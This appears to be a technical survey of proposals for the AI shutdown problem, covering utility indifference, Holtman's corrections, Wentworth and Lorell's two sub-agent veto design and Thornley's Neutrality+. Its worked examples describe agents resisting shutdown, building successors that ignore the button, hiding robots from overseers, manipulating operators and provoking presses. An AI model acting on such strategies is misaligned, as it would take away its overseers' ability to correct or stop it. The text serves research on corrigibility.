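Armstrong and O'Rourke propose an option between the two, called a policy counterfactual. The agent's reward depends on what would have happened if it had followed some default policy, which its actual behavior cannot change. At the concert, the designers ask whether a customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. This is equivalent to asking whether the customer is an adult, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults.

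If the method were applied to the shutdown button, the agent would respond to the presses that people would have made if it had followed the default policy. An arm that it built itself would therefore make no difference. But the agent would also ignore a press by programmers alarmed by something it had done, if the default policy would not have alarmed them, and those are the presses that matter most. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method isn't useful when humans want control over the agent in the actual world.

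One proposal for removing the incentive is a causal counterfactual, which makes the reward depend on rare events that the agent cannot influence. The robot then gets a reward of 1 for a drink if a human checked the customer and found a valid identity card, −1 if a human checked and found none, and 0 if there was no check. Extra wristbands don't change who is an adult or whom the humans check. To use this with a shutdown button, designers would need events that stand in for a press and for its absence, and that the agent cannot affect or rule out in advance. The agent would also care only about the rare cases in which these events occur, so it would again be attracted to a promise of benefits only in those cases.

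### Making shutdown look less valuable

The arm works by raising the bonus in the compensation term. Holtman discovered that an agent could also gain by lowering the penalty, and called the result virtual self-sabotage. He found it when he could not prove his design correct without assuming that the world behaves the same way whichever reward function the agent contains.

Without that assumption, the agent can build a device that reads the reward function stored in its own computer and slows or stops the production of electric cars if it finds the pure shutdown reward. After a real press, the agent still contains its combined reward function, so the device does nothing. But the penalty is calculated for an imagined agent with only the shutdown reward, and the device would sabotage that agent. This shrinks the penalty without changing the real agent's output.

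Using the earlier numbers, suppose the bonus is 10 and shutting down is worth 5. The agent normally receives 5 + 10 − 5 = 10 after a press. If the device reduces the value the imagined agent can achieve to 0, the real agent receives 5 + 10 − 0 = 15, so it has an incentive to get the button pressed. Holtman's simulated agent built the device whenever it had the option and then lobbied for an earlier press.

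He first suggested shielding the computer so that no device could read the reward function. He found this unsatisfying because an agent with mistaken beliefs about physics might build a useless device that it expected to work, and the expectation alone would raise its estimate. His revised correction keeps the agent's real reward function in the imagined computer and changes only how the imagined agent chooses, so a device has no difference to detect.

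### Successors that ignore the button

Under Theorem 6 in the 2015 paper, an agent won't make the machines and programs it builds obey the shutdown button if doing so lowers its normal utility at all. Compensation for the actual result has the same problem. If a machine that obeys the button is worth 9.9 to the agent and one that ignores it is worth 10, the agent builds the one that ignores it. If someone then presses the button and the machine keeps running, the agent may get 0 for shutdown instead of 5, but the penalty also falls from 5 to 0, so the agent receives 10 either way.

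Similarly, the delivery driver won't spend an extra minute on a road that passes close to both the airport and the harbour. That road would leave her better prepared for a call, but the firm will compensate her from wherever she is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* likewise found that its version of indifference gave systems no reason to preserve shutdown in their subagents.

The formula with interventions in both branches does better here, because shutdown utility counts whether or not anyone presses the button. The machine that obeys scores 9.9 + 5 = 14.9, and the one that ignores the button scores 10 + 0 = 10. Carey and Everitt credit causal indifference with this improvement, which gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown instructions and to avoid building subagents that resist them.

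The drawback is that designers have to choose the scale of U_S again, which the 2015 formula had made unnecessary. If shutdown were worth only 0.05 instead of 5, the agent would save the 0.1 and build the machine that ignores the button. Even with a generous scale, an agent may come across a project whose normal utility outweighs any loss of control. That could easily happen when U_N is wrong, which is when programmers most need the button.

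Holtman deals with the problem by adding a penalty of 10,000 to the normal reward in any state from which an agent with the shutdown reward could achieve less than a set minimum. He tested it in a world where the factory will lose the ability to make electric cars at the tenth step unless the agent gives up making one car at the third. Without the penalty, the agent did not give up the car, so after the button was pressed it made electric cars for three steps and then could make nothing. With the penalty, it gave up the car and kept the ability to make electric cars.

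In another test, the agent could build a second assembly line run by a subagent, which either stopped on the agent's signal or never stopped. The agent was indifferent between the two without the penalty, but built only the stoppable line with it. Holtman also tried applying only 90% of the correction, which lets the agent give some weight to what happens after the button is pressed. That agent also chose the stoppable line, but it lobbied a little.

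Critics have argued that the corrected agent will prefer successors that ignore the button, so it isn't indifferent. A small example, with illustrative numbers and no discount for later rewards, shows why. A machine will make one car at each of 20 steps, and people will press the button after the fifth step. One model of the machine makes only petrol cars, while the other switches to electric cars when someone presses the button. The agent chooses a model at the start and can do nothing afterwards.

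With the normal reward before the press and the shutdown reward after it, the petrol machine is worth 10 − 30 = −20 and the switching machine is worth 10 + 15 = 25. But the correction replaces the value of everything after the press with its value under the normal reward. Fifteen petrol cars are then worth 30 and fifteen electric cars 15, so the agent values the petrol machine at 10 + 30 = 40 and the switching machine at 10 + 15 = 25, and it chooses the petrol machine, which does not respond to the button.

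This doesn't contradict the simulation. Holtman's stoppable subagent obeys a signal from the main agent, and an imagined agent with only the normal reward would never send that signal, so both assembly lines keep making petrol cars in the imagined future and are worth the same. A machine that watches the button directly would stop even in that future, because the button has already been pressed there. The critics are right about such machines, at least for the design without the penalty.

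The penalty can reverse the choice if designers set the minimum well. At the start, an agent with the shutdown reward would get −40 from the petrol machine and −10 + 15 = 5 from the switching machine, so a minimum of 0 would rule out only the petrol machine. But the penalty covers only what the shutdown reward measures. Holtman gives the example of a subagent that makes petrol engines. His shutdown reward counts finished cars, so none of his agents has a reason to make sure the engine line can be stopped. He expects capable agents would usually want to keep control of their subagents anyway, because their plans might change, but this prediction about agents in general isn't part of his proof.

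He does prove that the agent will not tamper with its own shutdown reward, as long as a press is possible and certain assumptions hold. If the agent replaced that reward, it would score lower on the original after a press. The penalty in the correction would not fall to match, because it is based on what an agent with the original shutdown reward would have achieved. But a separate machine that ignores the button does the same damage whichever agent is in charge, so the proof doesn't settle the critics' objection.

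### Is the narrow problem solved?

In 2025, one defender of compensation calculated at the moment of the press claimed that it fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent from one utility function to another at any time without giving it a reason to control the switch. The claim holds for the coin and the lottery. It also holds for guarding the button or provoking a press, as long as normal utility doesn't depend on the button. The bystander's gift shows that this condition matters, and the claim doesn't cover successors.

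Holtman goes further and considers the technical problem of corrigibility mostly solved, even for very advanced systems. He adds that the 2015 paper proved only that one approach fails, not that the problem is impossible to solve. But his case for meeting the five desiderata relies partly on conditions outside the compensation term. Buttons must be hard to tamper with, and agents must have their own reasons to want control over their subagents. An engineer who expects to use several layers of protection might accept this solution, but someone who wants the utility function alone to guarantee corrigibility will not.

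Holtman also concedes that no design is corrigible in every possible world. In one of his simulations, a visiting cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it will delete the correction from its reward function. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then went back to lobbying against the button being pressed. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars. A much larger penalty would cause other problems, because the agent might devote too many resources to guarding against meteorites, or give in to anyone who made even an implausible threat to alter its reward function.

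The correction also leaves the agent as careless about its future as the 2015 formula did. In another run, Holtman's agent could stop production for one step to build a line that would make 20 petrol cars at a time instead of 10. It built the line at the sixth step, just before the button was pressed, and never used it. The agent had predicted exactly when the press would come but did not use that prediction when deciding to build.

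Carey and Everitt are less positive than Holtman. They write that no algorithm so far meets all of the informal criteria for corrigibility in the 2015 paper, and they include his design among the indifference methods that fall short. They prefer to define success by the agent's behaviour and its results. They give the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after the user does.

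They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. It must shut down, along with any subagents, whenever the human asks. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse on average. And it must be safe to shut down, so that it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable. They prove that people with such an agent are, on average, no worse off than at a chosen neutral level.

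Compensation does little to satisfy the second condition. An agent that gains nothing from preventing a press has no reason to deceive its programmers about the button, but it also has no reason to inform them. Carey and Everitt find this fault even in causal indifference. If the agent notices an error in its goal that the programmers have missed, it loses nothing by staying silent, and they may never press the button.

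## Does splitting the agent into two sub-agents avoid the problem?

Splitting the agent removes its reason to build the arm and gives one sub-agent a reason to keep successors responsive to the button. But the agent still accepts foolish bets, and neither sub-agent has a reason to let people reach the button.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) proposed the design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. They keep the earlier model, with a possible button press between two actions, but put two planners inside the AI. The normal sub-agent maximises U_N and the shutdown sub-agent maximises U_S, each under a different intervention on the button:

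Normal sub-agent: E[U_N | do(not-Press), observations]

Shutdown sub-agent: E[U_S | do(Press), observations]

The normal sub-agent plans as if some outside force will keep the button unpressed whatever anyone does, and the shutdown sub-agent plans as if such a force will press it. The AI takes an action only if both agree to it, and otherwise takes a default action that the designers chose in advance. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the sub-agents can negotiate and make binding contracts, and that the default isn't the best possible result for either.

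The normal sub-agent assumes the button won't be pressed, and the shutdown sub-agent assumes it will. They can therefore agree that the shutdown sub-agent gets full control of the second action if the button is pressed, and the normal sub-agent gets it otherwise. Each gives up control only in the case it treats as impossible, so neither expects to lose anything. The AI then pursues the right utility function whether or not the button is pressed.

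Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show why parties with different beliefs make such bets. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer to bet, although neither cares about the colour. In general, under any deal that can't be made better for one party without hurting the other, the robot gives more weight over time to the party whose predictions fit what it observes. A party that gave zero probability to what happened is left with no weight, which is what happens to the sub-agent that was wrong about the button.

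### A party with a stake in shutdown

The veto handles successors better than the compensation formulas did. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a machine that obeys the button (worth 9.9 in normal utility, and 5 in shutdown utility after a press) and one that ignores it (worth 10 and 0). Suppose the default action would give 4 in shutdown utility. These figures, like those for the bets and bargains below, are illustrative. The shutdown sub-agent plans for a press, so it vetoes the machine that ignores the button, which would give it less than the default. The normal sub-agent then accepts the obedient machine and loses only 0.1.

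Causal indifference favours the obedient machine only if the scale of U_S is large enough, but the veto works at any scale. If the designers divided every shutdown utility by 100, the obedient machine would give 0.05, the default 0.04 and the other machine 0, so the shutdown sub-agent would still veto the other machine. Even an enormous gain in U_N wouldn't change its decision, because it doesn't value U_N.

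Apart from the veto, the two designs are close. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is efficient for two parties, in the sense that neither can gain without the other losing, exactly when it is optimal for a single agent that tosses a weighted coin to decide whose beliefs and goals apply. With weight w on the normal sub-agent, an efficient bargain over the first action therefore maximises

w × E[U_N | do(not-Press)] + (1 − w) × E[U_S | do(Press)].

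This is causal indifference, with w setting the scale. The veto also rules out any bargain that leaves either sub-agent worse off than the default.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that the minimum doesn't forbid every successor that ignores the button. The AI can build a machine that maximises only U_N, as long as the machine leaves U_S no lower than the default would.

### Is the design another outcome pump?

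One reader of the proposal recalled that an agent assigning zero probability to a press would use its button as an outcome pump, by having it pressed whenever things went badly, and asked whether the normal sub-agent would do the same. The reply was that an outcome pump needs a mechanism that causes the press, and both sub-agents plan as if no such mechanism existed.

The coin example supports this. Under an intervention on the button, the arm doesn't benefit the normal sub-agent, and the shutdown sub-agent expects the same shutdown utility with or without it. If building the arm uses any resources, the normal sub-agent has no reason to agree to it. The sub-agents also don't mix real results with imagined ones, which the single agent did when an intervention only replaced the condition in the compensation term.

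The two sub-agents avoid the outcome pump because their designers apply the intervention to the button, in addition to whatever their decision theory does with the agent's own acts. Causal decision theory, the other explanation in the reply, isn't enough by itself.

The reply conceded that a causal design is likely to have the usual trouble with puzzles like Newcomb's problem. If a predictor simulates the AI together with its button, intervening on the real button does not affect the simulated one. The suggested remedy was to intervene on every simulated copy as well.

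### The lottery objection

Another commenter argued that the sub-agents would still agree to manipulate the button. Somebody has entered the AI in a paperclip lottery, and winning would bring it a great many paperclips and make it harder to shut down. The commenter reduced the story to three equally likely cases:

| Case | Normal utility | Shutdown utility |
|---|---|---|
| The button is down | 0 | 0 |
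| The button is up | 0 | 0 |
| The AI gains control of the button | 6 | −6 |

The sub-agents only need to agree on what the AI will do if it gains control. Suppose first that they evaluate their options by ordinary conditioning. If the AI would press the button, the normal sub-agent expects 0, because the only unpressed case is worth 0. The shutdown sub-agent expects −3, the average of the pressed cases, which are worth 0 and −6 in shutdown utility. If the AI would leave the button alone, the normal sub-agent expects 3, the average of the unpressed cases, which are worth 0 and 6. The shutdown sub-agent expects 0, because the only pressed case is worth 0. Both sub-agents therefore gain 3 by agreeing that the AI will leave the button alone.

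Under their agreement, both sub-agents manage the news. The normal sub-agent adds a good case to the set it counts, and the shutdown sub-agent removes a bad case from its own set. Over all three cases, average normal utility is 2 and average shutdown utility is −2 whatever they agree. The agreement's only real effect is to lower the chance of a press from two in three to one in three, and the presses it prevents are all in cases where the AI has become hard to stop.

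Such a deal would be unacceptable even if it kept the overall chance of a press constant. In the discussion of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a post on how agents trade some presses for others, one answer is that people want to choose when to press the button. An agent takes that choice away both when it adds unwanted presses and when it prevents an equal number of wanted ones.

The reply to the lottery objection was that it used conditioning where the design uses an intervention. Under an intervention, gaining control of the button gives the AI no power over whether it is pressed, because the sub-agents have already set its state. Each therefore averages over all three cases:

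| Sub-agent and method | AI would press | AI would not press |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, conditioning | 0 | **3** |
| Shutdown, conditioning | −3 | **0** |
| Normal, intervention | 2 | 2 |
| Shutdown, intervention | −2 | −2 |

If the sub-agents reason with interventions, neither gains from the agreement. The objector confirmed that the objection assumed an ordinary conditional, and then saw only two flaws in the causal version, both unrelated to the lottery. First, the AI can't give a coherent probability that the button will be pressed, because one sub-agent assigns it 0 and the other assigns it 1. Second, the AI has no incentive to give people access to the button.

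### Bets that both sub-agents accept

Wentworth and Lorell are least confident of their claim that the AI won't manipulate the button. They worry that bets with outsiders who have ordinary beliefs might give it a reason to. According to one commenter, the AI will bet that the button moves independently of the people who press it.

Suppose people push the button half the time and it always works. A stranger offers to pay the AI 2 if the people and the button disagree, and to take 1 if they agree. The normal sub-agent imagines a button that stays up whatever people do, so it expects a disagreement whenever they push, which is half the time. The shutdown sub-agent imagines a button that goes down by itself, and expects a disagreement whenever nobody pushes. If both utility functions count the winnings, each sub-agent values the bet at

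(0.5 × 2) − (0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

Neither sub-agent vetoes the bet, so the AI loses 1 every time. The veto protects the AI from bets that appeal to only one sub-agent, but this bet appeals to both because they make the same mistake.

An agent with true beliefs can have the same fault. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a three-sided die that almost always lands on a blank face. On one of the two rare faces, an invisible mechanism holds the button up, and on the other it pushes the button down. The agent counts normal utility in the first rare case, shutdown utility in the second, and nothing when the die lands blank. It knows that people almost certainly control the button, but it accepts the same bets because people can't affect the button in the only cases it cares about.

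The post describes a second, more dangerous problem. In some cases where the mechanism holds the button up, people push it, find that nothing happens and try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The agent therefore prefers to prevent this resistance, perhaps by manipulating people psychologically. A normal sub-agent has the same incentive, since it too plans for a button that stays up even when people push it. The shutdown sub-agent would veto the manipulation only if U_S counted the harm.

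One suggested fix for the bets is to add a third sub-agent that has ordinary beliefs, doesn't care what the AI does, and trades with the other two. It would profit from their mistakes until the AI's overall probabilities became sensible. But a trader that makes money from the real state of the button might bring back a reason to influence the button, and the commenter who suggested the fix had no good argument either way.

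### Who looks after the button?

The shutdown sub-agent would not veto the button's removal. It plans as if the button will be pressed anyway, so it sees no loss in removing it. The designers can only hope that the normal sub-agent, which expects the button to stay unpressed, won't spend anything on removing it. If the button's parts were useful, both sub-agents might agree to take it apart.

Both sub-agents want an accurate signal, because each is sure that the button will end up in its favour and so a faulty reading could only make it lose control. A commenter worried that the AI would copy itself onto other machines without the part that carries the signal. The reply was that both sub-agents would insist on keeping that part accurate.

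But the button can be read accurately even if people can't reach it. The objector in the lottery exchange pictured it in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors, with no people inside. People might cut its wires or block the camera, and all of both sub-agents' influence depends on the reading. *Stop button towards a causal solution* quotes a critic of a related design who imagines an AI that locks every door leading to its button. That AI gives weight to people's wish to shut it down only when an outside intervention produced the wish, so it would give no weight to a wish that real people formed for ordinary reasons.

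Wentworth and Lorell say that their AI has no particular concern for maintaining the button or for the people who operate it. If one of its actions killed the operators as a side effect, their deaths alone would give neither sub-agent a reason to object.

### Bargaining and the default action

The obvious default is to do nothing, since that is unlikely to be very bad for people. But doing nothing may also be the best result the shutdown sub-agent can get, in which case the sub-agent will veto everything else. Wentworth and Lorell therefore need a U_S that ranks some useful action above doing nothing. One commenter thought that choosing the default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

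Another proposal was to add an action that does nothing and gives the shutdown sub-agent a reward of 1. The normal sub-agent could veto this action too, so the shutdown sub-agent would have something to bargain for. The shutdown sub-agent might let the AI work during the first step in return for a promise that it could collect the reward if the button is pressed. It would then accept any work that lowered its shutdown utility by less than 1. The designers would again be choosing a number that sets how much risk the AI may take, which the veto had seemed to make unnecessary.

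When many plans beat the default for both sub-agents, they still have to agree on how to divide the gains. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the normal sub-agent, so that people can see how the AI behaves when it mostly pursues U_N. A commenter doubted that this means anything while both sub-agents hold a full veto. Suppose one plan improves on the default by 9 for the normal sub-agent and 1 for the shutdown sub-agent, and another improves on it by 5 for each. The shutdown sub-agent can threaten to veto everything except the second plan. If the normal sub-agent believes the threat, it should accept, because a gain of 5 is better than none. But if it has already threatened to veto everything except the first plan, they both end up with the default.

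The commenter considered making some vetoes fail occasionally, or giving the sub-agents different expectations about each other's threats, but both ideas seemed likely to cause new trouble. The sub-agents might also not bargain at all. Before the button is pressed, each would benefit from disabling the other and its veto, and a much more capable sub-agent might succeed. Wentworth and Lorell list this among the problems they have not solved.

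### More than one chance to press

The two-step model gives people one chance to press the button. In a longer run, an early deal between the sub-agents could leave people with only that one chance. A commenter imagined the normal sub-agent proposing a successor that pursues U_S forever if someone presses the button in the first round, and U_N forever if nobody does. The shutdown sub-agent expects a press in the first round, so it agrees. If nobody presses the button in that round, as is probable, the successor has no further use for it and may well destroy it.

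Wentworth and Lorell's extension to many rounds addresses this by using one sub-agent for each time at which the first press could come, and another for the possibility that it never comes. The sub-agent for time T maximises U_S under an intervention that keeps the button unpressed before T and presses it at T. The sub-agent for the second round would veto the early deal, because it plans for no press in the first round and then a press that the successor would ignore. This protection covers only the rounds that have a sub-agent. If the designers covered ten rounds, the sub-agents could make the same deal about the tenth.

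Each added sub-agent also has a veto. Suppose the default gives 0 at every step, while an investment gives -1 now and 10 at every later step. A sub-agent that is sure of a shutdown at the second step expects only the loss, and could block the investment even if a press that early was very unlikely. The reply to this example was that U_S need not count the loss, since it can be unrelated to U_N. That is true, but the designers would then have to write a shutdown utility that allows every sacrifice worth making and still penalizes anything that makes shutdown unsafe.

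If each of 100 sub-agents had an independent 1% chance of vetoing a plan, all of them would accept it only about 37% of the time. With 1,000 sub-agents, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000. The number of sub-agents grows much faster if designers use the same method for instructions other than shutdown, as Wentworth and Lorell hope. Twenty yes-or-no instructions have more than a million possible sequences, and designers would need a separate sub-agent for each one.

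The commenter who raised this problem still thought the design plausibly solves the shutdown problem. Sub-agents for neighbouring press times want nearly the same things, so they tend to veto the same things, and adding more of them needn't stop the AI from acting. Another commenter accepted this for a button that people can press at any moment, but suspected that the design would then no longer guarantee that the AI won't manipulate them.

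## Does an agent with no preference about when it is shut down still manage the news?

An agent with no preference about when it is shut down still manages the news. It judges an act by the act's average result given each possible shutdown time, and it can raise those averages by choosing which outcomes lead to an early shutdown. Thornley, who designed the agent, concedes this but expects it to cause little trouble in practice. His replies are convincing when the stakes are small and the agent has no easy way to leave a machine or program acting on its behalf.

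### Comparing only lives of equal length

The two sub-agents of the previous design each plan as if an outside force controlled the button. Thornley instead keeps a single agent with accurate beliefs and restricts its preferences. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under his main condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent can prefer one three-step trajectory to another but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

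An agent that earns money for its user might therefore prefer earning 5 in three steps to earning 4 in three steps, but have no preference between either and earning a million in four. Under utility indifference, a small error in the compensation would make the agent prefer one branch. POST does not need exact compensation, because improving a trajectory never makes the agent prefer it to one of a different length.

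In practice, agents choose between lotteries, since any act leaves some chance of shutdown at each time. Thornley argues that a competent agent will never give a possible shutdown time zero probability, because no evidence could then change its mind and it would accept any bet against that time, whatever the odds. He derives Neutrality from POST and some further conditions. Neutrality is roughly the condition that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one shutdown time to another. He compares the agent to a customer at an ice-cream shop where a wheel picks the flavour, who won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel if he has no preference between the flavours.

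Suppose a paperclip-making agent can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip at the first step and has a 10% chance of surviving to make 2 more. If it resists, it makes none at the first step but has a 90% chance of making the 2 later. Resisting has the higher expected total, 1.8 against 1.2. But if shutdown comes early, allowing yields 1 paperclip and resisting yields 0. If shutdown comes later, allowing yields 3 and resisting yields 2. Allowing is better in both cases, so a neutral agent always allows shutdown.

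Neutrality is silent when one act does better given an early shutdown and another does better given a late one, as with most investments. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent calculates the expected utility of an act separately for each shutdown time, t, and adds up the results. With the weights written out, the score is

Σ w(t) × E[u | shutdown at t; a],

where Σ means adding over all shutdown times, one of which is "never". An ordinary maximiser would use the real probability of each shutdown time given the act, P(t | a), instead of the weight w(t). Designers set the weights in training, and the agent's acts don't change them. It therefore behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes, although it may know perfectly well that it can.

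### How this differs from assuming no press

The 2015 formula keeps only the term of this sum in which the button stays unpressed, so its agent may invest for a future it is unlikely to have, as Armstrong's and Holtman's agents do. A neutral+ agent (one that satisfies Neutrality+) can do better. In the earlier example, a task was worth 10 today or 11 tomorrow, with a 99% chance of a press tonight. If designers give an early shutdown 99% of the weight, finishing today scores 10 and waiting scores 0.11, so the agent finishes today.

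However, the weights don't change when the agent learns that a press is more or less likely. If designers set them for a world in which presses are rare, the agent will wait until tomorrow even after hearing that someone is on the way to press the button.

Neutrality+ still uses conditioning, now once for each possible shutdown time, so the agent can still manage the news. Suppose the coin decides what the agent can earn after the moment of a possible press, 10 for heads and 0 for tails, and the agent earns nothing if it is shut down early. If the agent only watches, its expected earnings given a late shutdown are 5. If it builds the arm that presses the button on tails, a late shutdown happens only on heads, so those expected earnings rise to 10. Its expected earnings given an early shutdown stay at 0, so the agent builds the arm.

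The agent would gain nothing from the arm if the coin's value counted in full no matter when shutdown came and the two times had equal weight. The late term would rise from 5 to 10, but the early term would fall from 5 to 0. Managing the news therefore benefits the agent mainly when the good outcome takes time to exploit. The weights also limit the gain, as in Arbital's fixed-weight design. With equal weights on two shutdown times and a perfect subagent, the one-in-a-million lottery ticket is worth 500,000 utils to the agent, half its value under the 2015 formula.

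### A robot that resists shutdown after good news

Thornley's own example involves resisting shutdown. An agent earns $1 at each of the first two steps and sees the result of a coin toss at the first. After heads, it will earn nothing at the third step and shut down at the fourth. After tails, it could earn $3 at the third step, but people will probably shut it down before it does. The agent can build a robot, before the toss, that will resist shutdown on its behalf after tails. (The January 2026 text of the paper has the robot act after heads, but the probabilities fit only if it acts after tails.)

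| Outcome | Total earned | Without the robot | With the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, shutdown at step 4 | $2 | 50% | 50% |
| Tails, shutdown at step 3 | $2 | 40% | 10% |
| Tails, shutdown at step 4 | $5 | 10% | 40% |

Given shutdown at the third step, the agent has earned $2 with or without the robot. Given shutdown at the fourth, the expected total without the robot is

[(0.5 × 2) + (0.1 × 5)] / 0.6 = 2.5,

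and with the robot it is

[(0.5 × 2) + (0.4 × 5)] / 0.9 ≈ 3.33.

The robot makes no difference if the earlier shutdown happens and is an improvement if the later one does, so even plain Neutrality implies that the agent builds it.

This is an odd result for an agent that is supposed to be neutral about shutdown. The robot only moves 30% of the probability from a two-step life that earns $2 to a three-step life that earns $5. The agent has no preference between those two lives, yet it reliably chooses to move the probability. It does so because the added $5 cases raise the average of a group that already contains the $2 cases from heads.

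The coin matters because the chance of early shutdown depends on how it lands. Suppose instead that people would shut the agent down at the third step in 80% of cases whether the coin landed heads or tails. A robot that cut that chance to 20% after either result would leave the late average at $3.50, so the agent wouldn't pay for it. A robot that cut it only after tails would raise the average to $4.40. As with the arm, the agent gains by making shutdown depend on luck.

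### Why the agent changes its mind after the toss

Thornley shows that neutral agents violate Independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries. His example has three lotteries over lives of one or two steps:

- X has an 80% chance of a one-step life earning 1 and a 20% chance of a two-step life earning 6.
- Y has a 20% chance of a one-step life earning 1 and an 80% chance of a two-step life earning 5.
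- Z is a two-step life earning 1.

The agent prefers X to Y, because they are equally good given one step and X is better given two. But it prefers a half-and-half mixture of Y and Z to the same mixture of X and Z. Given two steps, the mixture with Y is worth about 2.78 and the mixture with X about 1.83, because Y is more likely than X to last two steps and so counts for more in the average.

Choosing Y over X is much like resisting shutdown, because the agent gives up 1 in the longer life for a better chance of living it. Before a coin toss that decides whether it gets Z, the agent prefers Y to X for the case where it doesn't get Z. If the toss then comes out that way, it prefers X to Y. The compensated agent's preferences reversed for a similar reason, but here the reversal is also Thornley's main defence against managing the news.

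### Can the agent commit itself in advance?

Suppose the coin has landed tails and there is no robot. If the agent leaves things alone, it has an 80% chance of earning $1 more before an early shutdown and a 20% chance of earning $4 more before a later one. If it resists, at a cost of $1, it has a 20% chance of earning $0 and an 80% chance of earning $3. Leaving things alone is better by $1 whether the shutdown comes early or late, so the agent doesn't resist. Thornley concludes that the agent can manage the news only if it can bind itself, or some other agent under its control, to do something that it won't want to do once the news arrives.

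But an agent that can write software can often bind itself this way just by leaving behind a program that checks the result and acts on it. The same loophole appeared earlier, when designers recalculated the compensation after every observation and the agent had its subagent watch the draw.

The agent might not even need a program. Thornley's protection against money pumps is resolute choice. If the agent applied resolute choice to all its plans, it could decide before the toss to resist shutdown after tails, and then do so even if that took a sacrifice it would otherwise have refused to make. Designers would have to train the agent to stick to its plans about trades but not to plans to resist shutdown.

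Thornley also worries that an agent might notice that violating Independence leaves it open to exploitation by money pumps, and change its own preferences. If it came to prefer Y to X, it would start resisting shutdown openly, without needing a commitment. He expects such changes to be difficult and to have significant drawbacks, and thinks that people can increase both the difficulty and the drawbacks.

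### How much do commitments cost?

His second reply is that a robot takes resources. If it costs $1 at the first step, the expected total falls from $2 to $1 given the earlier shutdown and from $2.50 to about $2.33 given the later one, so the agent leaves the button alone.

The agent would build a cheaper robot, paying up to about 42 cents if it gives the two shutdown times equal weight. (This and the following variations are illustrative arithmetic based on Thornley's example.) Thornley wants designers to make the agent act as if early shutdown were unlikely, so that it will invest for the long term. But if they do this by giving the later shutdown 99% of the weight, the agent will pay up to about 82 cents for resistance, almost twice as much.

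The most an agent would pay also rises with the prize. If tails were worth $3,000 instead of $3, an agent with equal weights would pay up to about $417. A fixed cost can therefore deter an agent from managing the news when the reward is small but not when it is large, which may be when people most want to be able to step in.

### Would people notice the robot?

Hiding a robot usually costs more than building it in plain view. Thornley compares a hidden robot that costs $1 with a visible one that costs 50 cents. The visible one leads people to shut the agent down immediately in 99% of cases, and the hidden one in 1%. The agent ignores this difference because it doesn't care how likely each shutdown time is. If shutdown comes at the third step, the agent ends up with $1.50 after building the visible robot and $1 after building the hidden one. If it comes at the fourth step, the totals are about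 $2.83 and $2.33. If the agent builds either, it builds the visible one, and people can switch it off.

This works as long as people respond to a suspicious robot by shutting down the agent. If they would instead dismantle the robot and let the agent carry on, the agent gains by hiding it. Suppose a robot costs nothing to build and 10 cents to hide, and people always dismantle a visible one. The expected totals stay at $2 and $2.50 with a visible robot and become $1.90 and about $3.23 with a hidden one. If the weights are equal, hiding is better overall, so the agent hides the robot. One reply is that people who caught an agent preparing to resist them would surely switch it off while they still could. That prediction may fail if the agent is valuable or the robot looks harmless.

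### A benign commitment?

Thornley's last reply concerns an agent that can commit itself secretly and with little effort. He expects it to arrange to shut itself down immediately after any news except the very best. This would give the agent nearly all the benefit of managing the news, so it would gain little by also arranging to resist shutdown.

The robot example shows why. Suppose the robot arranges to shut down as soon as it sees heads, after earning $1. Every life that lasts until the fourth step then follows tails and earns $5, so the robot could not raise the average for lives of that length. Competent agents already assign a small probability to such an immediate shutdown, which is worth $1 under every option and so doesn't affect the comparison.

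| Option | Expected total given shutdown at step 3 | Expected total given shutdown at step 4 | Real expected total | Chance of running until step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 2 | 2.50 | 2.30 | 60% |
| Build the robot | 2 | 3.33 | **3.20** | **90%** |
| Shut down after heads | 2 | **5** | 1.80 | 10% |

The agent prefers the third option, even though it earns the user the least. Thornley calls such a commitment fairly benign because nobody loses control of the agent. But the commitment is another case of the outcome pump, and an agent that works only after getting the best news is of little use the rest of the time.

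The commitment is also less benign if the agent cannot shut itself down. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal. If only people can send that signal, the agent has to make them want to send it, perhaps by arranging to do something alarming after bad news. Neutrality+ offers some protection that the 2015 formula lacked, because it counts the damage, with a fixed weight, in the lives that end early. But this helps only if the agent cares about the damage in those lives, and an agent that cares only about paperclips would ignore it.

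### When survival is evidence of power

Another of Thornley's cases, Evidence of Power, involves no commitment. The paperclip-making agent can again allow shutdown or resist it, but now it treats having resisted and survived as evidence that it is powerful. A powerful agent could make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. Allowing shutdown is still better if shutdown comes early, by 1 paperclip to 0, but resisting is now better if it comes later, by 10 to 3. Neutrality no longer rules out resistance, and with equal weights Neutrality+ requires it, by a score of 10 to 4.

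Resisting shutdown sorts the cases much as the arm does. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, and resistance succeeds only if it is strong. Then the agent is strong in every case where it resists and survives, although resisting has not made it any stronger. Waiting to find out whether it is strong before acting doesn't help, because the agent can find out only by trying to resist.

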